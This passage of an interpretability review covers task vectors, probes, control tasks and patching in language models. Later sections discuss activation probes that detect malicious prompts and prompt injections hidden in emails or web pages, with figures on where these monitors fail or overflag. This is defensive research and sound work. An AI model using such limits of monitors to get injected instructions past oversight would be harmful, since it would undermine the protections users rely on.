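The heads could also differ partly because the baselines differ. A head that restores the right answer after shuffled examples may not be the one that restores it after a passage from Wikipedia, even if the model represents the task identically in both cases. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out a common representation that function vectors do not capture.

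In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) later applied the logit lens to the outputs of individual attention heads and looked for words that describe the task. They found a candidate task representation in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where one head's output decoded to "cities" for the capital task and to "companies" for naming the maker of a product. It decoded to "cities" whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples.

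Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of them were the same whether the task was given by instructions or by examples. They were largely different from the function-vector heads. The definition makes overlap between instructions and examples more likely, because a head qualifies only if it decodes to words from a fixed list for the task. The criterion is also loose, because one matching word among the top ten tokens in 10% of the prompts is enough.

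Patching provides better evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the outputs of these heads over prompts with instructions or examples, scaled up the averages and inserted them into prompts that specified no task. Averages from instructions and from examples had similar effects, but averages from a related task, such as currencies instead of capitals, did not work. Unlike concept vectors, these heads can therefore make a model perform a task, but the patch recovered as little as 10% of the model's performance on some tasks and as much as 90% on others.

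### Why the results for images look different

Luo and colleagues found that vision-language models form similar task vectors from text examples, image examples and instructions, and called these vectors invariant to modality and format. Their experiments varied and measured different things from the research on function vectors, so the two sets of findings may not conflict, even though they seem to.

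| Study | Formats compared | Vector | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Text examples, image examples, instructions | Whole hidden state in a middle layer | Patching, t-SNE |
| Opiełka and colleagues | English, French or Spanish, multiple choice | Sum of a few heads' outputs | Cosine similarity, steering |
| Davidson and colleagues | Examples, instructions | Sum of 20 heads' outputs | Overlap of heads, accuracy when added |
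| Yang and colleagues | Examples, instructions | Outputs of lexical task heads | Overlap of heads, patching |

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, each task had the same kind of answer in every format. The answer to a capital prompt was a city name whether the examples were words or flags, and both kinds of example used the same question-and-answer template. The experiments did not include multiple choice, which produced the sharpest separation between function vectors. Their result is closer to the finding that function vectors for open questions group by relation across languages.

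The vectors also contain different amounts of information. A whole hidden state includes the outputs of function-vector heads, concept-vector heads and lexical task heads, plus everything the MLPs have added, so it could work across formats even if one of these components changes completely.

Patching is also a more lenient test than cosine similarity. If text and image examples produced vectors with the same task part but different modality parts, patching could still give the right answer, as long as the modality part did not interfere. Luo and colleagues found that text vectors worked better than image vectors, which fits this interpretation. Their t-SNE plot cannot show whether the clusters come from tasks or from answers, because text and image prompts for the same task also share answer words.

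### A crossed design for the final hidden state

To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to vary task, format and answer vocabulary independently. Li and colleagues controlled for vocabulary in one analysis by decoding which of nine list operations the task was, when all nine used the same words. A further experiment could combine a similar set of tasks with different formats and several vocabularies.

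For example, the tasks could be to return the first item of a list, the last item, the alphabetically first item or the alphabetically last item. The lists could contain animals, cities or tools, and the prompts could use examples, an instruction or multiple choice with word answers. This gives 36 combinations, and 50 prompts for each would make 1,800 in total. Every answer should be a single token, every prompt should end in the same token, and every word should be the right answer equally often for each task.

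The most useful comparisons would be between prompts that have the same query and answer but different tasks. For the list "cat, dog, owl", both the first item and the alphabetically first item are "cat". Any consistent difference between the final hidden states must come from the task or from the examples or instructions that specify it. The hard examples in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* are a less strict test, because grouping by answer could also have separated them.

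Researchers could then compute an RSA score for each factor, including the individual answer, and train a probe to predict the task. They should test the probe on a format or vocabulary absent from its training data, since otherwise it could learn a separate rule for each combination of format and vocabulary.

| Result at the last layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours share a task across formats and vocabularies | The states cluster by task |
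| Task clusters appear only after subtracting each format's average | Format shifts all tasks in a similar way and hides a common task part |
| Task clusters appear within each format, but a probe fails on a new format | The model encodes the task differently in each format |
| States cluster by answer, but a probe separates tasks with the same answer | Task information remains but does not determine the clusters |
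| States cluster by answer, and no probe separates tasks with the same answer | The states mainly encode the answer, with no linearly accessible task information |

The second result is plausible. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts across several prompt formats in three models. Ten directions accounted for 71–75% of the changes between formats, so a new format moved most of the vectors in similar ways. Final hidden states could shift in the same way, although these vectors do not represent tasks and are not the concept vectors of Opiełka and colleagues.

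The fourth result is at least as likely under the readout argument, because two tasks with the same answer can still differ in their lower-probability tokens.

Researchers should repeat the analysis at every layer, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. If the middle layers clustered by task across formats and the last layer clustered by answer, the difference would show how the representation changes on the way to the output. If no layer clustered by task, the lack of task clusters might be due to the choice of tasks or too few examples in the prompts.

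List operations are a narrow kind of task, and models may handle them differently from factual questions. A second set of prompts could ask for a country's capital or its largest city. Both tasks use the same countries, and their answers largely overlap. For France, both answers are Paris, while for Australia the capital is Canberra and the largest city is Sydney.

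## Does the model use the task information that a probe can read?

A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses the task information it contains. In some cases, researchers could identify the task from a hidden state, but patching that state into another prompt did not make the model perform the task. One small model performed two tasks well even though a probe could not clearly tell them apart.

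### How a task probe works

With more than two tasks, a linear probe has separate weights w_k and b_k for each task k, and it predicts the task with the highest score:

s_k = w_k · x + b_k

Researchers measure its accuracy on hidden states that they kept out of training.

These extra states are essential because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels. For example, the weights (1, −1, 1) give positive scores to the hidden states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and a negative score to (0, 1, 0). Changing the signs of the weights can produce any of the other seven labellings. In general, if n vectors x_i are linearly independent, the equations w · x_i = y_i have a solution w for every choice of labels y_i.

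Li and colleagues trained each of their task decoders on 1,050 hidden states, about 75 for each of 14 tasks. If we gave random task labels to 1,050 hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, each with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe could almost always reproduce every label, but it would be right only about one time in 14 on new states with random labels. Even with about 8,200 examples, twice the number of dimensions, a linear probe could fit half of all possible two-class labellings.

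Testing a probe on new states exposes this kind of overfitting only if those states don't share the features the probe overfitted to. For example, if only the capital task has countries as queries, a probe can learn to identify the task from "Italy" and "Japan", and it will still be right on new prompts that reuse those countries.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used the same tag wherever that word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus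 its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, default size | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the default MLP can memorise nearly all of the random tags, and even the linear probe gets 71.2% of them right.

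Control tasks can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because it could identify individual words more easily there. A small difference in task decoding between a middle layer and the last layer could have a similar cause.

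In a control task, the random labels must follow some feature that the probe could use. If each example had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new examples, and every probe would look selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, omits this requirement and describes control tasks simply as assigning random labels to inputs.

Later researchers disagreed about what control accuracy means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble natural language, because it forces a word like "love" to be always a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on random tags. This made the method look unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper argues that the hidden states may contain what the control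 task requires, so the probe may not be solely responsible for the score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states, which also reflects how hard the labels are to learn.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to modern models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperform this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

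A useful control for task probes would be to assign each query word a random label and use the same label in every prompt. High accuracy on these labels would mean the probe can identify the query, which might be enough to identify the task if each task has its own queries.

### Testing on new sources

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how well a probe that distinguishes malicious prompts from benign ones transfers to new data. The probe used the last-layer hidden state at the final token of the user's message. In a chat model, this is slightly before the final position because a few formatting tokens follow the message.

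The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. Across four models, the AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The probe could partly rely on recognising the dataset, because six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the model's activations with 89% accuracy. The probes that Sahoo and colleagues trained on types of reasoning had the same problem.

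The best token to probe also varied between datasets. On one set of harmful requests, the last-layer probe was 65% accurate at the final position and 43% at the end of the user's message. On a set of attacks hidden in emails, it was 29% accurate at the final position and 71% at the end of the message.

### Removing what the probe found

A probe that passes all these tests still shows only that the information is present. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether the model uses it. The researcher trains a linear probe and deletes the part of every hidden state that lies along its weights:

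x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

To test whether a model uses the task information that a probe can read, researchers delete the directions the probe uses from the hidden state. They repeat this with new probes until none can predict the task label better than chance, then let the model continue from the altered states. If this hurts its predictions more than deleting the same number of random directions does, the model probably uses something in the directions the probes used.

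If deleting a direction changes the model's output, the model may have been using something other than the property the researcher had in mind. Fomin found that the directions identifying a dataset partly overlapped with those distinguishing malicious prompts, so deleting one kind of information can damage the other. Deleting the dataset directions also did not close the gap between familiar and new datasets. If a deletion has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because later layers might recover the task from a non-linear pattern or from other positions.

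No later layer can restore information deleted from the final hidden state, because the unembedding follows directly. Deleting a direction w from the normalised state z therefore changes the logits by exactly −((w · z) / (w · w)) W_U w. In the earlier example with "chilly", a probe on the third coordinate separated translation from antonyms perfectly. Deleting that coordinate changes the probability of "chilly" from 10.9% and 1.6% to 4.3% for both tasks. In the version with the tiny row, the deletion changes the probabilities from 4.36% and 4.28% to 4.32% for both. The probe can no longer separate the tasks in either version, but the prediction changes noticeably only in the original.

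### Readable at most tokens, transferable at few

Li and colleagues compared decoding with patching on the same tasks. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. The prompts consisted of examples such as "Q: Germany A: Berlin", with the same formatting tokens for every task.

They tested each decoder on the remaining 350 states and searched for the best layer to patch for each token and task. The task was readable throughout the prompt, but patching worked reliably only at the colon before the answer and almost always failed at the "Q", the "A", the newline and the colon after "Q". Decoding also became accurate earlier in the prompt than patching did.

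At the colon before the answer, adding examples usually improved results with the patched vector about as much as it improved ordinary performance. Two of the 14 tasks were exceptions: counting the colours in a list of three words (so "snake, gold, indigo" gives "two") and counting the fruits. All three Gemma models counted more accurately with more examples, but vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy.

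Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single vector may not be enough to start. But the vectors did transfer for finding the position of the colour or fruit in a list, which also requires checking each word. They also suggest that patching may overwrite useful information that the lower layers have already computed about the new list. Either way, the task can be readable at the token where patching usually works even when patching fails to transfer it.

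In Qwen3, the same two counting tasks failed, and so did English-to-French translation and picking the first of five words. Picking the first word is so easy that the failure probably reflects the method more than the task. Function vectors showed a similar pattern across tokens in Qwen3, but Li and colleagues could not get them to work in Gemma 3.

A hidden state may contain information the model can use even if patching it in at its own token doesn't make the model perform the task. When Li and colleagues took the state from the colon after "Q" and inserted it at the colon before the answer, the model performed some tasks. So the original failures depended partly on where they inserted the state.

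They also trained task decoders on the other formatting tokens and tested them on the colon before the answer, using 30 tasks in Gemma 3 27B. The decoders were 75% to 81% accurate on list operations and 100% accurate on the other tasks, compared with 3% for guessing. Tokens where patching works and tokens where it fails therefore carry a similar task signal, so this signal alone does not make a state transferable.

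The signal only partly overlaps with the main differences between transferable states. When Li and colleagues kept only the first 20 principal components of those states, accuracy stayed at 99% or higher on most tasks but fell to 35% on list operations.

### Vocabulary, layout or task?

Vocabulary could explain much of the decoding accuracy on the 14 tasks. Countries, French words, and product names as queries each appear in only one task. Even the two counting tasks differ in vocabulary, since one lists colours and the other lists fruits.

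Accuracy remained high on the nine list operations that share a vocabulary, so vocabulary does not fully explain it. But the operations differ in layout. Some use lists of three words and others lists of five, and the answers contain one, two, three or five words.

These two lengths divide the nine operations into five groups. For example, picking the first, middle and last word of five are in one group, and reversing a list of five and shifting it by one place are in another. A decoder that detected only the lengths and guessed within each group would be right 5/9 of the time, or 56%. Accuracy above this level requires information about the operation itself.

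These experiments leave the question largely open for the last layer. The main comparison between decoding and patching uses the middle layer where patching most often worked best. Li and colleagues also plot decoding accuracy for other layers, but they say only that it is high for most tokens and give no separate result for the final hidden state.

### Task decodability and accuracy

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) used two sets of tasks. Within each set, the tasks share the same inputs and layout. In the first set, the model receives a sentence and must return the first word of a particular type, such as a noun, verb or pronoun. In the second, it combines two five-digit binary numbers using one of six logical operators. For 01101 and 11100, AND gives 01100, OR gives 11101 and XOR gives 10001. Each set also has a control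 in which the answers are random. The prompt contains only examples, so the model has to infer the rule.

Task decodability measures how easily the task can be read from the hidden state just before the answer. It is computed from 100 states per task. Each state's task is predicted by majority vote among its ten nearest neighbours, drawn from the states of all the tasks, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Unlike a linear probe's accuracy, the score depends on the states being grouped by task.

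In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was highest at layer 15 of 32 for the word tasks and layer 13 for the logical operators. The score rose with the number of examples, but more for some tasks than others. With ten examples, AND, OR, nouns and pronouns formed distinct groups, while XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions overlapped with the random controls. The model tended to be more accurate on tasks with higher scores, and the same was true of Llama-3.1-70B and three Gemma 2 models.

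The answers may account for some of the grouping. For random inputs, a quarter of the digits in the answers are ones for AND and NOR, three quarters for OR and NAND, and half for XOR, XNOR and the random control. XOR and XNOR, the two operators that overlapped with the random control, thus have the same share of ones as it does. A classifier using only this share could be right at most 3/7 of the time, or 43%. The average score for this set with four examples was also 0.43. The match could be a coincidence, since four answers contain too few digits to estimate the share reliably, but the share of ones is a simpler explanation to rule out.

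Han and colleagues also followed the scores through the training of OLMo-7B, whose developers published intermediate versions. Decodability and accuracy gradually rose together. In a small transformer trained on four kinds of regression problem, the rise was more sudden, and the model's error on a kind of problem dropped as the hidden states for that kind separated from the rest.

To test whether the model uses the encoded task, Han and colleagues replaced the hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B with the average state for the correct task, which improved accuracy by up to about 14%. Using the average state from the random control instead reduced accuracy by up to about 15%. For tasks that had overlapped with the control, the effects were only about 2% and 6%. This is good evidence that the model uses the information in these middle-layer states, although the average state may contain more than the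 task's identity.

They also fine-tuned either the first ten or the last ten layers, and separately tried stating the task in the prompt.

| Change to the model or prompt | Word tasks: decodability | Word tasks: accuracy | Operators: decodability | Operators: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Fine-tune first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Fine-tune last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
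| State the task in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Han and colleagues conclude that better task encoding improves performance, and fine-tuning the early layers did improve both. But the other results show that accuracy does not always follow decodability. Fine-tuning the last ten layers more than doubled accuracy on the operators, while decodability could not change because Han and colleagues measured it at layer 13, before any of the retrained layers. Stating the task raised decodability to 0.97 on the word tasks, but accuracy reached only 34.4%. A probe can therefore read the task clearly from a model's middle layers even when the model performs the task badly.

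### Solving tasks that a probe can hardly separate

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on two tasks that are easy to confuse. Each prompt has four examples and a query, all strings of five random symbols. The model must copy either the first or the last symbol of the query, and only the examples show which. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout training, while others started with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an even mix.

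All 100 models with the uneven start learned both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on an even mix. The researchers compared only models that were at least 90% accurate on both tasks. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the query's final position after each attention and MLP block. The probe could strongly read task identity only in the later layers of the models with the uneven start.

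The other successful models must also distinguish the tasks somehow to copy the right symbol. When Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of these models' second-layer attention with an average, accuracy fell to 51.9% on one task and 42.9% on the other. After they changed the examples to demonstrate the wrong task, restoring only the keys in that attention block recovered the original answers for both tasks.

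Keys are the vectors that determine which positions attention reads from. Task information may therefore be stored with the query's symbols, where it directs attention to the first or last symbol. The final position then receives the right symbol without needing a separate task label. Since the symbols are random, the copied symbol does not reveal which task the model performed. A probe on the final hidden state would miss task information that the model had used one step earlier at other positions.

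The models with the uneven start handled the tasks more separately. Disabling the same attention block reduced accuracy to 2.06% on copying the first symbol but left it at 99.1% on copying the last symbol, a task that depended mainly on the second MLP. An MLP works on one position at a time, so it needs the task information to be at the final position, where the probe can read it.

The difference affected later training. When Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned the models to refuse one task, those trained on an even mix also began refusing the other task, while those with the uneven start mostly did not.

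### Detecting an injected task

Reading a task from activations is useful in security. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a model processes for a user. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) tried to detect from activations when such instructions pull a model away from the user's task.

Their system, TaskTracker, records the hidden state at the final position before and after the model reads the outside text, and takes the difference. A linear probe uses this difference to predict whether the text contained an instruction. Training used harmless instructions, while the test set included malicious requests, coding tasks and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. The table gives the AUC on the test set for five of the six models.

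| Model | Best layer tested | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.994 | 0.972 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.994 | 0.933 |

At the last layer, the probe uses the difference between two final hidden states, so these states contain information about added instructions. The prompt makes this more likely because it ends by asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The first word of that list depends on the requests, and the model predicts it from the final hidden state. In preliminary tests on Mistral 7B, however, probes on single layers worked just as well without this ending.

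The AUC for Phi-3 14B fell from 0.996 to 0.934 on a private set of about 13,000 harder cases, including long documents and other languages. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989.

Abdelnabi and colleagues checked whether the signal came only from a change of topic or from the presence of a question. They compared direct instructions to answer a question with passages that worked the same question into the text ("you may be wondering..."). In Phi-3 3.8B, the AUC for telling the two apart was 0.577 at layer 7 and 0.994 at the last layer.

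This still does not show that the model has adopted the injected task. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a second kind of probe to measure how far the activations moved from the user's original task. The distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected instruction. But firmly telling Mixtral to ignore instructions in the text reduced the distance to the level measured for clean text, so the signal depends on more than the words of the injected instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it remains unclear what the activations capture.

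Newer probes of this kind monitor agents, which read emails, files and web pages over many steps. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested them on six open models. In the usual test, the probes had an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00. A classifier that had no access to the model, and used only seven numbers about text lengths and the position in the conversation, reached 0.91 to 0.98.

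A stricter test compared each attack with the same moment in the same conversation without the injection. The usual probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training data reduced these rates to 17% and 11%, and the probes still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

In applications that were not in the training data, the retrained probes flagged only 6% of the conversations without an injection and caught 82% of the successful attacks. However, they caught only 58% of the attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the usual probes.

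## Can one vector hold a whole task?

A single vector is often enough to make a model perform a task with one-word answers. It works much less well when a task runs in two directions at once or when the answer has several parts. In a form-filling experiment, the model needed a different vector for each part of the answer. The model also computes a new final hidden state at every token of a long answer, and none of these states has to contain the whole task.

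### Ten examples combined into one

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like one extra example in the prompt. They derive this from simplified transformers, whose attention has no softmax, trained on random regression problems. Each problem has a hidden matrix W. The examples are pairs x_i and y_i = W x_i, and the model must predict y for a new x. One layer of attention does this best by estimating the matrix from the examples:

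W′ ∝ Σ y_i x_iᵀ, summed over the examples

With enough varied examples, this sum is close to a multiple of W, so W′x points in nearly the right direction.

Dong and colleagues then put an empty token between each x and y to play the part of the arrow. The first layer of the trained model filled it with a weighted sum of the examples, x_tv = Σ β_i x_i and y_tv = Σ β_i y_i. If this vector goes into a prompt without examples, the model has only one pair to learn from, and the estimate becomes

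W′ = y_tv x_tvᵀ, so that W′x = (x_tv · x) y_tv

The prediction is a multiple of y_tv whatever the query is. A matrix with this property has rank one.

Pretrained models show some signs of the same process. Dong and colleagues used gradients to estimate which tokens mattered to each other in each layer. By this estimate, the final arrow token depended on all the example answers in layer 12. Inserting the task vector worked best in the next layer, layer 13.

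### A swap that one example cannot specify

Suppose the task is to change the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". Let the vector for "a" be (1, 0) and the vector for "A" be (0, 1). Two separate examples, one in each direction, give a matrix that swaps the two coordinates, and the model answers both queries correctly.

If we combine the examples into one, with weights of 0.8 for "a → A" and 0.2 for "A → a", the input is (0.8, 0.2) and the output is (0.2, 0.8).

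| Query | Match with the combined input | Prediction | Top answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | (0.16, 0.64) | A | A |
| A | 0.2 | (0.04, 0.16) | A | a |

The model answers "A" to both queries and is right half the time. Equal weights produce a tie for both, and reversing the weights makes the model answer "a" to both.

Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can send x to y and y back to x only if y = x (copying) or y = −x (negation). Both outputs are multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1.

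The proof requires the output to be exactly right, but a language model's answer is correct as long as the right token scores highest. With weights of 1 and −1, the combined example has the input (1, −1) and the output (−1, 1). The predictions are (−1, 1) for "a" and (1, −1) for "A", so the top answer is right in both cases. But this works for only one pair of letters, because all predictions are multiples of one vector and can therefore have at most two different top answers.

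The same argument would also rule out a one-way task such as converting the 26 lowercase letters to capitals, which needs 26 different answers that a rank-one matrix cannot give. Yet task vectors do this well in practice. A pretrained model must therefore do more than the simplified one, probably by taking the letter from the query and only the case from the vector.

### Two-way tasks in Llama

To test the prediction, Dong and colleagues mixed ordinary tasks with their reverses. For example, the correct answer to the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d". Each query still has only one right answer. The table shows accuracy in Llama-7B with ten examples.

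| Task | One-way, examples | One-way, vector | Two-way, examples | Two-way, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small letter and capital | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Present and gerund | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| Present and past | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| English and French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |

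The case task is the clearest failure, because the model does it perfectly from examples in its prompt. With the vector, it usually gave the right letter, but in the wrong case about as often as the right one. The past-tense and French results are weaker evidence, since the model also did badly on those two-way tasks from examples.

Copying and antonyms worked, which Dong and colleagues explain as the two exceptions in their proof. Antonyms only loosely match negation, though, because the vector for "cold" is not simply the vector for "hot" with its sign reversed. The failures may also have a simpler explanation that doesn't require a limit on rank. If the vectors for "to capitals" and "to small letters" point in different directions, a prompt that mixes the two tasks could produce an intermediate vector that is no closer to one than the other.

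If one vector amounts to one example, several vectors should help. Dong and colleagues inserted a different task vector at every arrow of a prompt that also contained examples. With four examples, Llama-13B's accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with several. The gain is small, but the model already had four example pairs to work from.

### Vectors that change with the query

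Another way around the limit is to compute a different vector for each query. *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) trained a small network to do this for GPT-2. The network takes the query's hidden state and a summary of ten examples, and outputs a vector that is added halfway up the model. On turning present-tense verbs into gerunds, GPT-2 Large was 83% accurate with this method, 82% with the examples in the prompt and 57% with a single trained vector. On turning past tense into present, the three accuracies, in the same order, were 89%, 18% and 62%.

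Antonyms were the hard case, with the query-dependent vectors reaching 30% and the single trained vector 42%, compared with 70% for examples. Jhingran argues that word endings follow rules the model already has, while antonym pairs are arbitrary and must be memorised. This conflicts with the idea that antonyms are easy because they resemble negation, although the two experiments used different models and methods.

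Ordinary task vectors scored 10% or less in GPT-2, and Jhingran attributes this to the rank limit too. But these were one-way tasks, and the corresponding vectors worked well in Llama-7B, so the cause may lie in GPT-2.

The summary of the examples mainly selected among tasks the network had trained on. Swapping in another task's summary reduced accuracy to 6% or less, and the network almost always failed on a task left out of its training. Middle layers again worked best. On the gerund task, accuracy was 88% at layer 18 of 36 and 57% at layer 30.

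Kwon and colleagues, whose method adds a query-dependent correction Wh to the final hidden state h, start from a different question, which is how to tell a good task vector from a bad one without labelled answers. They propose that the model's predictions with the vector should match its predictions with the examples. Their measure is the average KL divergence between the two, taken over the possible labels:

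d = average over queries x of KL(P_examples(· | x) ‖ P_vector(· | x))

For four earlier kinds of task vector, lower d went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6. Minimising d directly would require repeated training steps. Kwon and colleagues instead fit W to the final states, which has an exact solution and also limits how large d can be. They use 256 queries and don't need their labels.

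| Method | Average accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| No examples | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 66.8% |
| Task vector from one layer | 70.8% |
| Distribution-matched correction | 75.5% |
| 30 examples in the prompt | 82.7% |

The advantage of 9.2 points that Kwon and colleagues report over the best earlier method comes from LLaMA-2-13B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 4.7 points.

A matrix fitted to 256 queries can have a rank of up to 256, so the correction can vary in many more ways than a rank-one mapping allows. The task information is then spread over a matrix of almost 17 million numbers, outside any one hidden state. Every task also had a short list of one-token labels, so matching the first token's distribution was enough. That doesn't test whether the correction would work for longer answers.

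Saglam and colleagues added vectors at every layer and reached a related conclusion. They attribute their method's success to bringing the distribution of the last hidden state closer to that of a model that performs in-context learning well.

### How task vectors form in training

Ordinary training does not always produce a compact task vector. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on regression problems and looked for a hidden state that would make the model solve a problem without examples. In a three-layer model trained on linear regression, the best hidden state, from layer 2, gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The model's error was lower when it was given the examples.

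Attention patterns suggest how the vector forms. Each answer position attended to itself and to the previous answer, so the model could update its estimate of the task with each example. The next input attended mainly to the latest answer. Plots of the hidden states at the answers showed the tasks separating by the end of layer 2, but the groups still overlapped.

These vectors appeared only when the prompt began with a special token and had nothing between input and output. Yang, Lin and colleagues found no sign of them when a token like the arrow separated the two. They suggest that pretrained models can use the arrow because they have learned what it means, whereas in a small model it is only a placeholder. Dong and colleagues did find task vectors at the arrow in their simplified transformers, but the arrows improved accuracy only when training randomly deleted tokens, because they then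 served as spare copies of the examples.

As Yang, Lin and colleagues added layers, the task information spread across them and no single layer held a distinct vector. In models with eight layers, inserting a vector gave results little better than guessing, although the models still solved the problems from examples. A model can therefore learn a task in context without storing it in one place.

To create stronger vectors, Yang, Lin and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

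loss = error with the examples in the prompt + error with only the query and an inserted hidden state

The researchers choose in advance which layer the inserted state comes from. The model can reduce the second error only by storing what it has learned from the examples in that state. When the chosen layer was a middle or late one, the eight-layer models performed almost as well from the vector as from the examples, and their ordinary accuracy did not drop. Some also did better on unfamiliar prompts, such as one in which the rule changed after a few examples.

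The extra loss lets developers choose where the model encodes the task. Developers of large language models don't usually train with such a loss, so researchers have to search for the right layer and position, and may not find a compact representation of the task.

### Features for detecting and executing a task

A task vector may be made up of parts. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to decompose task vectors, mainly in Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can look up which texts activate each feature.

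Applying the autoencoder directly gave more than ten features per task vector, most of them irrelevant. One reason is that a task vector is an average over many prompts, while the autoencoder had learned from individual hidden states. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the feature weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = error of the model when steered with the rebuilt vector + λ Σ |θ_i|

The second term pushes unneeded weights to zero. In tests on several models, this removed 50–80% of the features while keeping the vector's effect.

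Two kinds of feature emerged. Task-execution features are active just before the model has to carry out the task. One for antonyms is active at "and" in the phrase "hot and cold", before the second word appears. Task-detection features are active once a task has been completed, at the answer. In prompts with examples, they appear at different tokens:

| Token | Share of execution activity | Share of detection activity |
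|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Answer | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Input | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| New line | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The detection features worked best at layer 11 and the execution features at layer 12. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detection features, the matching execution features became much less active for most tasks, but not for gerunds or people's professions. This result supports the view that the model detects the task at the example answers and attention carries that information to the arrow, where the execution features become active.

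Most execution features improved only one task when added to a prompt without examples. Translation tasks were an exception, since they shared a general feature and apparently had a separate one for the language. This fits the finding that function vectors sometimes combine by addition.

The optimisation selects whatever features make the steered model succeed, so it cannot by itself show that the model normally uses them. The features' activity in ordinary text and the removal experiment are better evidence of normal use. All the tasks were simple ones of the kind Todd and colleagues used.

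Because of this split, the antonym task may be identifiable from the hidden state at an answer token and from the one at the next arrow, but through different features. A probe trained at one position could therefore fail at the other.

### Several tasks in one prompt

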